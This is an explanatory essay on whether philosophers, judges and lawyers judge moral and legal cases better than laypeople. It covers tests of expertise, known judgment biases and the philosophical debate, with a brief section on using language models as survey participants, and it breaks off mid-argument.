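# Expertise in Moral and Legal Judgment, and Whether AI Models Judge Like Experts

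## What expertise is and how it can be tested without an answer key

Moral and legal expertise is the ability, if it exists, to judge moral and legal cases reliably better than untrained people do. Moral philosophers, judges and lawyers are the obvious candidates. Some philosophers and legal scholars think long training improves a person's judgment of such cases, while others think it mainly improves her arguments for judgments she would have made anyway. Researchers have tried to find out through experiments that give the same short written cases (vignettes) to professionals, ordinary people and, more recently, AI systems that produce text.

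In one case of the kind they use, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Should she pull the switch? In another, a mayor approves a new highway link although he knows the construction will kill animals living on the site. The law punishes killing such animals only if it is intentional. Is the mayor guilty?

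It is hard to show that the apparent experts, such as a professor of ethics on the trolley case or a criminal judge on the mayor case, answer better than a passer-by, because nobody has a list of correct answers to score them against. An autopsy can prove a doctor's diagnosis wrong, but there is no comparable check on a verdict about the trolley case. An appeal court can overturn the judge, but that only adds the opinion of more judges.

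### Performance, knowledge and reputation

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as domain-specific knowledge, gained through experience or training, that leads to superior, reproducible performance. The performance must be reproducible because luck can make anyone look good in a small sample. They also warn against treating skilled reasoning as proof of skilled performance. Their example is an astrologer who has plenty of specialised knowledge and reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour, but whose predictions don't match what happens.

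Researchers who study professionals at work often have no performance scores, so they ask colleagues who the experts are. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) give the example of a fire captain who counts as an expert because colleagues say the fire would have spread less had he been in charge. Kahneman and Klein accept such a consensus only where there is evidence that it reflects real success, and the damage a fire leaves provides some. A philosopher's standing rests largely on what other philosophers think of her arguments, and a judge's rests on an appointment. People with such standing may judge cases better, but their standing doesn't show that they do.

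The dispute over moral and legal expertise is about how well experts judge. Few people doubt that philosophers know more about ethics than other people do, or that judges know more about law.

### When practice produces skill

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein admired the intuitions of firefighters and nurses for much of his. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, and they jointly argue that practice produces skilled intuition under two conditions. First, the environment must have regular patterns, so that cues a person can notice reliably indicate what will happen. Second, the person must have a chance to learn those patterns through prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

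Chess meets both conditions. The same configurations come up often, and a blunder usually has bad consequences within a few moves. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. A classic experiment supports the idea that chess skill lies in recognising such patterns. Masters who glanced at a position from a real game could reconstruct it better than weaker players, but their advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random.

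In a long-running study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who forecast political events years ahead did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this failure to the task, because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to foresee that far ahead. Experts can forecast other things well. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and in research that Larrick and Feiler cite, it rained on 90% of the occasions when they had put the chance at 90%.

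Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century physician seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true. A more common problem is that people get feedback on only some of their decisions. Managers find out how the people they hired turned out but seldom learn about the ones they rejected. Similarly, a judge who refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court.

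In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, test pilots and accountants were among the good performers, and court judges were among the poor ones, along with stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think that such "fractionated" expertise, in which professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, is the norm. Shanteau's list therefore does not settle whether court judges are good at telling intention from carelessness, since a judge could be excellent at that and poor at predicting who will reoffend.

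Learners can also build on earlier work. Medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they see a patient, and law and philosophy have their own recorded cases and arguments. But inherited beliefs are only as good as the testing behind them, and doctors bled their patients for centuries because they inherited a belief that had not been properly tested. People disagree about whether a philosophy seminar provides anything like the feedback that skill requires. A philosopher's own confidence can't settle the question because, as Kahneman and Klein stress, people have no inner sign that distinguishes a skilled intuition from a faulty one.

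### Scoring judgments when the right answer is in dispute

Without an answer key, researchers look for properties that good judgments should have whatever the right answers are. *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) proposed that any expert must show both discrimination, which means responding differently to different cases, and consistency, which means treating similar cases alike.

In moral and legal research, one common test changes something that should make no difference, such as the wording, and checks that the judgment stays the same. Another changes something that should matter and checks that the judgment changes too. Giffin and Lombrozo, in *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*, offer a pair of cases for the second test. Annette lights a small fire in her backyard, meaning it to spread and burn down her neighbour's house, and it does. Blane lights an identical fire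 to burn some brush, and it spreads by accident to his neighbour's house. Both people act the same way and cause the same damage, but only Annette intends it. The law calls the state of mind that guilt requires, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, mens rea, which is Latin for "guilty mind".

Suppose three people rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much blame Annette and Blane each deserve. Each person reads both stories twice, once in plain wording and once in lurid wording with the same facts. The ratings are invented.

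| | Flat rater | Careful rater | Swayed rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annette, plain wording | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Annette, lurid wording | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Blane, plain wording | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Blane, lurid wording | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Average shift caused by wording | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Average gap between Annette and Blane | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The flat rater resists changes in wording better than the swayed rater, but her judgments are useless because she cannot tell an arsonist from a gardener who started a fire by accident. The swayed rater does badly on the wording test but still recognizes this difference, which is the one that matters. A study that reports only resistance to irrelevant changes can therefore mistake a rater who also ignores relevant differences for an expert.

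The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which the 2003 paper introduced, guards against this by dividing discrimination by inconsistency. The usual calculation takes the variance between different cases over the variance between repetitions of the same case. If the two wordings count as repetitions, the figures in the table reduce it to a short formula:

index = 2 × (gap between cases)² ÷ (shift from wording)²

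The careful rater scores 2 × 25 ÷ 1 = 50, and the swayed rater scores 2 × 16 ÷ 9, or about 3.6. The flat rater's score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The index can also give a high score to a rater who responds to irrelevant differences. A rater who always blamed left-handed defendants more than right-handed ones would score very well, because the ratings would discriminate sharply and consistently. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, and in ethics and law that is part of what people disagree about.

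A simpler test is consistency over time, which means giving a person the same case again some weeks later and comparing the two judgments. This kind of inconsistency can make judgments much less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles. The researcher then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. When tested on new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model had no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the clinician's policy the same way every time.

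The remaining test is agreement among experts. Researchers collect answers from trained professionals and use them as a benchmark for ordinary people or AI systems answering the same questions. Agreement is easy to measure, but it doesn't prove that the professionals are right, since they may agree only because they had the same teachers. When they split evenly, as they may on a hard dilemma, the benchmark has no single answer to match.

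### Four effects and their standard vignettes

An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by the order in which cases appear. Researchers usually test for it with the trolley problem. In one version a bystander saves five people by pulling a switch, and in another she saves them by pushing a man into the trolley's path. Half the participants judge the switch first and half judge the push first. If the two halves rate the switch differently, the order caused the difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, used dilemmas of this kind to compare professional philosophers with other people. Someone new to the cases can learn from the first and reasonably revise her view of the second. A specialist who has known both cases for years has less reason to do so, since a settled view should be the same in either order.

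A framing effect is a change in judgment caused only by wording. The standard example is the "Asian disease" problem, in which an outbreak threatens 600 lives. One group of participants chooses between a programme that will save 200 people and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Another group reads that under the first programme 400 people will die, and that under the second there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Both groups have the same options, so anyone whose choice depends on whether the outcomes are given as lives saved or as deaths has responded to the wording.

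The other two effects concern intention, so the law's categories matter. The encyclopedia entry *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) sets out the four culpable states of mind in the Model Penal Code, on which many American states base their criminal codes. A person causes a result purposely if bringing it about was her conscious object, and knowingly if she was practically certain that it would happen. She causes it recklessly if she went ahead despite a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if she was unaware of a risk that she should have noticed. The mayor at the start knew that the animals would die, but their death was not his object, so under the Code he caused it knowingly but not purposely.

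Ordinary usage is less consistent. Knobe (2003) showed this with a now-famous vignette in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care about the environment and wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and causes the harm. A second version is almost identical but replaces "harm" with "help". Of the people who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said that he did not help it intentionally. The side-effect effect, or Knobe effect, is this tendency to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is harmful but unintentional when it is helpful. Knobe recruited his 78 participants in a Manhattan park, and they were a lay sample, meaning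 that they had no professional training in the field.

The severity effect is the tendency to judge an act more intentional when its bad side effect is more serious. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, tested professional judges for this effect using the case of the mayor and his highway. In the severe version, the animals in the construction zone die. In the mild version, the work disturbs them for a while. The mayor's foresight and aim are the same in both. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde argue that whether he acted intentionally should not depend on how bad the harm was, though the law may have good reasons to punish the graver harm more heavily.

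Not everyone counts these last two effects as mistakes. On one view, the wish to blame someone distorts people's judgment of his state of mind. On a rival view, which Knobe himself came to defend, moral considerations are part of the concept of acting intentionally, so people who call the chairman's harm intentional are using the concept competently. If judges show the side-effect effect too, the first view implies that their training failed to remove a bias, while the second implies that they understand the word as everyone else does. Order and framing effects are much harder to defend this way, so they are better evidence of unreliable judgment.

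### Rules and standards

Legal questions differ in how much of an answer key the law provides. A rule fixes its conditions in advance, so if the speed limit is 50, there is little room to dispute that a car doing 70 broke it. A standard requires judgment in each case. Negligence, for example, depends on whether a person took reasonable care, and no text lists everything that reasonable care includes.

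With a rule, an experimenter can check whether a participant's answer follows the text, but a rule's text and purpose can conflict. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about a sign that bans vehicles from a park. The words seem to exclude an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor, while the purpose of keeping visitors safe would let it in. *Experimental Jurisprudence* also describes the reverse problem, in which a man walks through the park swinging a chainsaw. He has no vehicle, but he defeats the rule's purpose. An experimenter who marks one answer to such cases as correct has taken a side in legal theory. With a standard, there is usually no text to check against, so the experimenter has to rely entirely on the substitute tests.

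### Language models as survey participants

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. To use one as a survey participant, a researcher sends it the same vignette and question that human participants received, usually with an instruction to answer on the same scale, and records the output. Most models pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and researchers repeat it many times. The spread of a hundred answers from one model does not correspond to the spread of opinion among a hundred people, because all the answers come from a single system.

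The set-up has to fit the effect being tested. To test for an order effect, the researcher puts both cases into one conversation and varies their order. For most other comparisons, she starts a new conversation each time so that an earlier case cannot influence a later answer. When a vignette is famous, a model that gives the usual answer may be repeating what it absorbed about that one story. Knobe's chairman vignette, for example, has been in print since 2003, and a model's training text very probably includes it along with the published results and two decades of commentary. Careful researchers therefore add reworded or newly written cases.

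## The case for and against moral expertise

For much of the twentieth century, leading moral philosophers denied that their training qualified them to tell anyone what to do. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. A philosopher can analyse what people are doing when they call an act wrong, he thought, but the analysis gives her no authority over which acts are wrong. C. D. Broad thought that ethical theory helps a person act rightly about as much as the mathematics of a golf ball's flight helps her play golf. Peter Singer (2015) points out in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* that Broad did not entirely follow his own view. In a wartime article, Broad denied that moral philosophers have any business telling people what they ought to do, but he came very close to telling a government what it ought to do when he went on to attack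 the tribunals that were examining conscientious objectors.

Singer has long argued the other side of this question. People who debate moral expertise have had at least four different abilities in mind. An expert on whether to eat meat, for example, might have better intuitions, meaning verdicts reached without conscious inference. Shown a hen in a cage, the expert would see correctly whether it is wrong to keep her there. Or the expert might be better at constructing arguments whose conclusions follow from their premises. The expert might know more of the relevant considerations, including those that count against the expert's own view. Or the expert might behave better. A person can have some of these abilities without the others, as many people can explain the case against eating meat but still eat it. Bonicalzi, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, sees no convincing reason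 to reduce moral expertise to a single model.

### Singer's argument from time, information and skill

Singer (1972) argues in *Moral Experts* that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and who has ample time, can be expected to reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who lacks these things. He reasons that a good person could follow her society's moral code without thinking if it were perfect and undisputed, but no society has such a code, so she has to work some things out herself. To decide whether to eat meat, for example, she needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and whether the world would have more food or less if people gave up meat. She then has to pick out the relevant facts and combine them with her moral views, while allowing for the chance that her own liking for meat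 is biasing her conclusion.

Singer was arguing partly against Gilbert Ryle, who thought that knowing right from wrong is mainly a matter of caring about it. In Ryle's view, a person can forget a historical date, but she can't forget that cruelty is wrong; she can only stop caring about it. Ryle inferred that an honest man is not an expert at anything. Singer replies that honesty is easy until it conflicts with something else. If a rich man overpays someone, should she tell him or give the money to famine relief? Caring about doing right doesn't answer that, and many well-meaning people have been badly wrong.

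This argument supports two of the four abilities, constructing arguments and knowing the relevant considerations, but gives much less support to the claim that philosophers get the answers right. Singer writes of a better chance of reaching "the right decision, or at least a soundly based decision", and the second half of that phrase is a weaker claim than the first. A conclusion can be soundly based on the evidence and a person's moral views and still be wrong because those views are wrong. Much of the information about meat also belongs to zoology and agricultural economics, in which philosophers have no training.

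Singer agrees with Ryle that good conduct requires caring, and nothing in Singer's argument suggests that philosophers care more than other people. But he thinks arguments can change behaviour. In his 2015 lecture, he describes Chris Croy, a community-college student in Missouri who gave a kidney to a stranger after his ethics class discussed Singer's essay on famine. Croy was taking an introductory class, so his story is evidence that an argument can lead a reader to act, but not that years of studying ethics make people good.

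Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, objects to the appeal to time because time helps people develop expertise but is not part of it. An expert cook, for example, works faster than a beginner. That seems right about skill, but a member of the public who wants a good answer may care only that somebody has spent years looking for one.

Mintz-Woo proposes splitting moral expertise in two. A strong moral expert knows the correct moral position and reliably draws the right conclusions from it. A weak moral expert knows the positions that might be correct and reliably works out what follows from each, without knowing which is true. The weak expert's arguments are valid, meaning that their conclusions follow from their premises, while the strong expert's are sound, meaning that they are valid and their premises are true. He claims only that philosophers have weak expertise,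 since a political scientist or a literary critic might hold the correct moral position just as reliably.

Singer's best-known argument shows the difference. Most people think it is seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but don't condemn someone who keeps money that could have saved a child in a poor country. Singer argues that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If he is right, people have to give up one of the two beliefs, but the argument doesn't establish which. Singer accepts this, and says that someone could escape his conclusion by saying that it is fine to let the child drown. Hardly anyone will say so, because of their intuition about the pond, so the case for Singer's conclusion is only as strong as that intuition.

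Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, tries to connect arguing well with being right. He imagines someone deciding how much to give to charity. She puts off the decision so that she can gather facts, think of similar cases and talk to people she respects. She expects to judge more accurately afterwards, since otherwise there would be no point in waiting. Lohmar then stipulates that she already has every empirical fact a philosopher would have, and gives her a philosopher's other advantages one at a time. She gets some of her best hours each week to think about the question. She reads what others have written about it, including Singer on the pond and his critics. Finally, she presents her view to colleagues, who criticize it. If she becomes more reliable at each step, Lohmar argues, then moral philosophers are already more reliable than the average person.

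The thought experiment is persuasive about careless mistakes, such as overlooking an important consideration or judging in one's own favour, but less so about the views she started with, because long reflection might only help her defend them better. Lohmar recognises this danger and replies that colleagues' objections should offset it, but that depends on how good the objections are.

### The expertise defence

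From about 2000, experiments suggested that ordinary people's intuitions about philosophical cases shift with the order of the cases and other irrelevant details. Some researchers concluded that philosophers should stop building theories on intuitions. Others reply that the participants had no philosophical training, so their mistakes don't show that trained philosophers make the same ones. This reply is known as the expertise defence.

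Defenders of philosophical expertise often compare philosophy with other fields. Kirk Ludwig points out that untrained people have poor intuitions about infinite collections (most find it absurd that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers), but nobody trusts mathematicians less for that. Timothy Williamson similarly argues that physicists needn't stop work to investigate their own competence just because undergraduates with no training in physics are bad at laboratory experiments. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to change an established method. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) argue in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* that the burden lies with the defenders, because the defence relies on the factual claim that training protects philosophers from the mistakes untrained people make. They find no good reason to accept that claim.

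In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini distinguishes two ways of defending the claim. One is to name a capacity that philosophical training improves, such as resistance to bias, and explain how the training improves it. The other, which she calls the analogy strategy, is to argue that what trained philosophers do resembles what experts do in fields where expertise is undisputed. The analogy strategy is easier to defend but less informative because it doesn't involve naming a capacity.

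Jesper Ryberg had attacked the analogy with two tests. The first concerns novices. Someone who barely knows chess has no immediate view about a complicated position, and Ryberg takes this as a sign that a master's intuitions come from experience. In ethics, novices do have strong immediate opinions, so he infers that philosophers' intuitions probably don't come from special experience. Rini answers that people with no training also have firm opinions about how objects fall, what their symptoms mean and whether a defendant is guilty, yet we don't conclude that physics, medicine and law lack experts. This reply seems right, because what matters is whether experience has improved an intuition, and the novice test only shows whether beginners have one.

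Ryberg's second test requires a way to assess judgments without making more judgments of the same kind. A chess player wins or loses whatever anyone's intuitions are, but a moral philosopher who rejects a theory because of its repugnant implications doesn't later find out whether she was right. Rini replies that philosophers check their intuitions through what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and intuitions to one another until they fit together, so they don't rely on an intuition to justify itself. She adds that physicists, doctors and lawyers also justify a claim by how well it fits with others, so a test that rules out moral expertise would rule out theirs too.

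The comparison with physics and medicine is strained. Observations in physics do depend partly on theory, as Rini says, but a physicist's confident prediction can still fail, and patients can die however coherent their doctors' beliefs are. Law is a closer match, since lawyers do assess judgments largely against precedents and principles. But it is disputed whether judges and lawyers judge cases better than other people, and Shanteau listed court judges among the poor performers. Expertise is therefore least secure in the field that most resembles ethics. The analogy strategy does show that a lack of chess-like scoring doesn't rule out good intuitions, but it gives little reason to think that philosophers have them.

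### Feedback, and who could identify the experts

Weinberg and colleagues doubt that philosophers' intuitions about cases get the kind of feedback that skill requires. A student who decides that pushing the man off the footbridge is permissible will never see a result that proves her wrong.

Defenders reply that philosophers get a lot of feedback from one another. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen recalls a graduate seminar in which the teacher answered every principle he proposed with a devastating counterexample, and changed the counterexample whenever Kauppinen revised the principle. *Forming Impressions* describes much of philosophy as people talking one another into what they consider better intuitions, which doesn't require anyone to be a recognised expert.

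Philosophers do get this kind of feedback, but it corrects some mistakes better than others. Colleagues can show a philosopher that her premises don't support her conclusion, or that she forgot a relevant case. They can also tell her that her verdict on the footbridge case is wrong, but then they are relying on their own verdicts. If everyone shares the same mistake, discussion will reinforce it. So the reply works for constructing arguments and knowing the relevant considerations, but only partly for intuitive verdicts.

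In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, Sarah McGrath (2011) raises a puzzle for people who believe that moral questions have correct answers independent of anyone's opinion. If they are right, we would expect some people to be better than others at finding those answers, and relying on them to be as ordinary as relying on a botanist. Yet relying on them seems odd, partly because someone who wants moral advice has no independent way to check who gets moral questions right. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's record with the weather, but people who want to check an ethicist's record have to use their own moral judgment, and if they could trust that, they wouldn't need the ethicist.

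McGrath's objection doesn't show that there are no moral experts. When two witnesses contradict each other, one may still be telling the truth, even if we know nothing else about them. Easy cases provide a partial check, since we can rule out anyone who approves of slavery. But almost everybody passes that check, so it can't distinguish philosophers from other people. An outsider can also notice when an adviser contradicts herself or gets her facts wrong, but this again checks only her arguments and knowledge. McGrath's objection is therefore serious for anyone who wants to use philosophers' verdicts as an expert benchmark.

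### Disagreement among the experts

Philosophers have disagreed about the main moral theories for centuries, which we wouldn't expect if they knew which one was true. Their disagreement also limits how many of them can be right. If 100 ethicists split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, at most 60 of them are right. If they divide evenly among three rival theories, at most a third hold the true one.

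The objection limits how reliable the experts can be, but expertise is comparative. Lohmar requires only that moral experts be significantly more reliable than the average person and meet some minimum standard, such as beating chance. If the 60 ethicists are right and the public is split evenly, the ethicists as a group have done better than the public. If the other 40 are right, the group has done worse, and we can't tell from the split alone which side is right.

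McGrath has also argued that disagreement undermines a person's claim to know who is right. Sherman (2014), who challenges this argument in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, explains that it implies people with controversial moral views are not entitled to think their own judgment more credible than that of people who reject those views. One natural answer is that they may have an advantage over those who disagree, perhaps because they have heard an argument the others haven't. Philosophers often have such an advantage over someone who has never studied the question, but rarely over another professor who has read the same books.

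Philosophers can also disagree about theories while agreeing about cases. According to Kauppinen, most philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley and impermissible to push the man, though they disagree about why. A notable dissenter is Judith Thomson, whose work did much to make the cases famous and who later decided that the bystander should not turn the trolley.

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, denies that moral philosophers are moral experts, though he rejects disagreement and the difficulty of identifying experts as grounds for scepticism. According to Mintz-Woo, Archard's reason is that moral philosophy draws heavily on common-sense morality, so philosophers can hardly claim a judgment that the public lacks. That seems too quick, because grammarians also start from how everyone else talks, and they know things about it that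 most speakers don't. But this knowledge doesn't make grammarians better speakers, and Archard may be right that philosophers' knowledge of moral thinking doesn't make their verdicts better.

### Taking an expert's word for it

Suppose our meat-eater gives up meat merely because she learns that a professor of ethics thinks it wrong. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* defines deference this way, as coming to believe something merely because one discovers that someone else believes it. Deferring to botanists about plants seems sensible, but something seems to be missing when she defers about meat. She can't say what is wrong with eating it, and she won't know what to think about eggs or leather until she asks again. Mintz-Woo cites Alison Hills for the view that people who act on moral testimony alone don't earn full moral credit, and some philosophers deny that such testimony gives knowledge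 at all.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a less dramatic explanation of why moral deference seems odd. Deferring to someone no better placed than oneself is odd on any subject, and most of us regard other people as our equals in moral matters. If this is the full explanation, it would be fine to defer to someone who really is better placed to make moral judgments. McGrath (2023) also thinks that moral deference sometimes makes sense, but adds that one can accept this and still be sceptical about full-blown moral experts.

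Whatever the right explanation, the objection concerns what the listener gets from the expert. The professor may be completely reliable even if her follower understands nothing. People can also use an expert without deferring to her. Lohmar suggests treating her disagreement as a reason to think again, and Mintz-Woo wants philosophers to give people arguments, so that they can understand what each position commits them to and choose for themselves. Arguments convey understanding that bare verdicts don't, so the objection is weakest against the abilities that philosophers already have the best case for claiming.

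### Kauppinen's defence of slow, comparative judgment

The claim that philosophers have better intuitions has so far looked like the weakest part of the case for moral expertise. But in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. Philosophers might be as prone as anyone to distorted first reactions and still be good at spotting and discarding the unreliable ones. Rawls recommended something like this in 1951, when he proposed that moral theory rely on "considered judgments", which are confident, stable and attentive to the facts of the case.

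Kauppinen argues that experiments in which irrelevant details seemed to sway philosophers don't test their skill as they actually use it. He says philosophers use cases to test a principle, and compare each case with others that differ from it in one respect rather than judging it in isolation, much as chemists mix substances with some idea of what might happen.

The doctrine of double effect says roughly that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing greater good, but not to intend that harm. It seems to explain why the bystander may turn the trolley but may not push the man, because only the pushed man's death is a means of saving the five. Thomson devised a third case, in which the side track loops back towards the five, who survive only because a large man on the loop stops the trolley. Many philosophers think the bystander may still turn the trolley, even though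 she apparently uses the man as a means, and this counts against the doctrine. Someone who considered only this case, without knowing the doctrine, would have little reason to notice what matters about it. For Kauppinen, the verdict is still an intuition because nobody infers it from a principle, though it may take a lot of thought to reach.

Kauppinen describes the skill as a disposition to avoid three kinds of error. A person can misunderstand the case, for example by missing that the large man's body is what stops the trolley. She can understand it but respond to something irrelevant, such as whether turning the trolley would be illegal. Or she can grasp everything relevant and still misclassify the act. Training plausibly helps with the first two. Kauppinen concedes that the third is harder because no observable sign, such as a liquid changing colour, shows that someone has wrongly called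 an act permissible. He argues that training can still help, because philosophers learn distinctions, such as that between violating a right and permissibly overriding it, and make a habit of discounting weak intuitions. Jeff McMahan, for instance, thought his theory gave the more plausible answer about a careful driver who is about to kill a pedestrian in a freak accident, but he declined to count this as a triumph because most people's intuitions about the case are weak.

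Kauppinen turns part of this defence into a testable hypothesis. He predicts that the way cases are presented will influence philosophers less as an experiment comes closer to ordinary philosophical reflection, as the morally relevant features stand out more equally, and as the intuition gets stronger. To test this, researchers could tell philosophers which principle is at stake, show them the comparison cases side by side and give them time. If the order or wording of the cases still affected their firmest verdicts as much as it does in ordinary experiments, that would count heavily against the hypothesis. Researchers would also need to give the same materials to people without philosophical training. If those people improved just as much, the hypothesis might still be true, but the improvement would be due to the materials rather than the philosophers' training.

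Kauppinen credits Rini with pointing out a further danger, that philosophers often already have a theory to defend when conditions are best for thinking about a case. Researchers could look for this by presenting the same case to some philosophers as a test of a theory they hold and to others as a test of one they reject. If the philosophers' verdicts tended to support the theories they held and count against those they rejected, what Kauppinen calls skill would look more like advocacy.

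Kauppinen doubts that any experiment can establish who is good at judging cases. He is convinced that McMahan and Frances Kamm are, because he has read many of their books, and he suspects that the only test may be to judge people's judgments in this way. But that test relies on the reader's own moral judgment, so it cannot meet McGrath's demand for an independent check. The kind of experiment he describes could show that philosophers' considered verdicts are steady, but it would not show whether they are true.

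## What legal training might add, and why studies of ordinary people cannot show it

Law schools come close to promising that they will make students better judges of cases, which philosophy departments seldom do. In the 1973 film *The Paper Chase*, which *Legal Reasoning* quotes at its start, Professor Kingsfield tells first-year students that they arrive with "a skull full of mush" and, if they survive, will leave thinking like lawyers. There are at least four accounts of what it means to think like a lawyer, and they make different predictions about how lawyers' verdicts will compare with other people's.

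### Four accounts of what lawyers learn

The most traditional account is that lawyers learn to apply rules accurately. *Legal Reasoning* describes this as the view that judges do something systematic and logical that only legally trained minds can do. Ordinary people have room to improve. In a 2011 study reported in *Experimental Jurisprudence*, Francis Shen and colleagues gave jury-eligible Americans stories about people who caused harm and asked them to sort the characters' states of mind into the Model Penal Code's categories. Participants recognised the purposeful and the blameless cases but struggled with the ones in between. When they set punishments instead, they treated knowing and reckless harm alike, even with the Code's definitions available. If the traditional account is right, lawyers should sort these stories better, and a likeable defendant or a horrific injury shouldn't sway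 them. Their advantage should be largest where a clear rule applies and smallest where a standard calls for judgment.

In *Legal concepts and legal expertise*, Kevin Tobia (2024) argues that lawyers acquire new concepts that share names with ordinary ones. His main example is intention in American tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Roughly, a person intends a harm in tort if she aims at it or knows that it is substantially certain to follow. Read literally, this would mean that a landowner who commissions a high-rise intentionally injures builders, since she can confidently predict that some will be badly hurt. Tobia quotes a passage that excludes such cases by limiting the test to harm that will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small group in one place. Ordinary speakers may well agree about the high-rise, but few could say where the law draws the line. The Model Penal Code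 draws a different line because it separates purpose from knowledge, so an American lawyer needs at least two legal concepts of intention as well as the everyday one. If Tobia is right, moving the same question from an everyday setting to a legal one should change the answers of people with legal training, as it did in his experiment, but not the answers of people without it.

Jiménez (2024), in *On Legal Expertise*, gives lawyers more authority than this. He holds that legal experts can reliably tell which legal norms are valid because they grasp the law's "deep cognitive structure", meaning the habits, commitments and values that characterise legal argument in a particular jurisdiction. He also holds that this expertise determines what the law is, so the law is more than its official texts. If he is right, expert agreement matters more in law than in ethics. Settled agreement among a country's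 lawyers that deception invalidates consent could help to make that the law there, whereas agreement among philosophers that the bystander may turn the trolley doesn't make it permissible. His account also implies that legal expertise transfers poorly between jurisdictions, so a French judge should have much less of an advantage on a question of Ohio law than on one of French law.

*Experimental Jurisprudence* cites critics who doubt that experts alone determine what legal terms mean, since judges and scholars often appeal to how ordinary people understand them. These critics also think it is circular to say that legal officials determine what "law" means, because identifying the officials requires a concept of law. This circularity is a problem for the concept of law itself, but it matters less for consent or causation, because everyone already knows who the judges are.

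Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar of the mid-twentieth century, credited experienced judges with "situation sense", a feel for what kind of situation a case presents and which considerations belong in it. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* defends a related view of how lawyers use precedents. It argues that drawing an analogy begins with seeing a similarity, and that what a person sees depends on her knowledge, training and experience. Suppose that innkeepers must repay guests for any theft, while railways must repay passengers only if the railway was careless. A thief then robs a passenger's locked cabin on an overnight ferry, and a court must decide whether the ferry is more like an inn or a train. A layperson can list many similarities to both, but on this view an experienced lawyer notices at once the ones that matter, such as the passenger having to sleep behind a door to which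 the company holds the key.

More recently, the legal scholar Dan Kahan has used Llewellyn's phrase for a professional habit of judgment that keeps judges' political outlooks out of their legal decisions, though not out of their other opinions. The skill should therefore not carry over to questions outside the law, and it largely didn't when Kahan's team asked judges about non-legal risks. It should also be most useful in cases the rules don't settle, where accurate rule-following helps least. And it should keep improving with years of practice, whereas a student could learn a new concept of intention in one term.

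Llewellyn was a legal realist, one of the scholars who doubted that rules alone explain what courts decide. *Legal Reasoning* describes a Legal Realist view that is less flattering to judges than his situation sense. It holds that judges reach a conclusion and then justify it, and that they are prone to the same reasoning problems as ordinary people. Psychologists who study bias often expect much the same. On this view, training improves the written opinion but does not change the verdict. An experimenter could test this by changing only how likeable the defendant is. If lawyers convicted the unpleasant defendant more often, to the same degree as untrained people did, but cited only statutes and precedents as their reasons, that would strongly support the realist view.

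A judge could fit several of these descriptions at once. She might have a distinct legal concept of intention and be good at spotting analogies in shipping cases, yet be unable to set aside her sympathy for a plaintiff.

### The missing premise

Studies of ordinary people alone cannot test any of these accounts, because each is a claim about whether or how lawyers differ from ordinary people. Yet according to Tobia, researchers often draw conclusions about legal experts' concepts from studies of ordinary people's concepts. He lists studies of the ordinary concepts of causation, consent, reasonableness, personal identity and law itself, including one of his own.

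A 1992 experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke illustrates the inference. Participants read about a speeding driver who has an accident that something else, such as an oil spill, also helped cause. He is hurrying home to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine, depending on the version. His driving is the same in both, but participants judged him to be more of a cause of the accident when he was hiding cocaine. Someone might reason from this to a legal conclusion as follows.

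1. Ordinary people judge that the driver with the cocaine did more to cause the accident.
2. So the ordinary concept of causation is sensitive to a person's motives.
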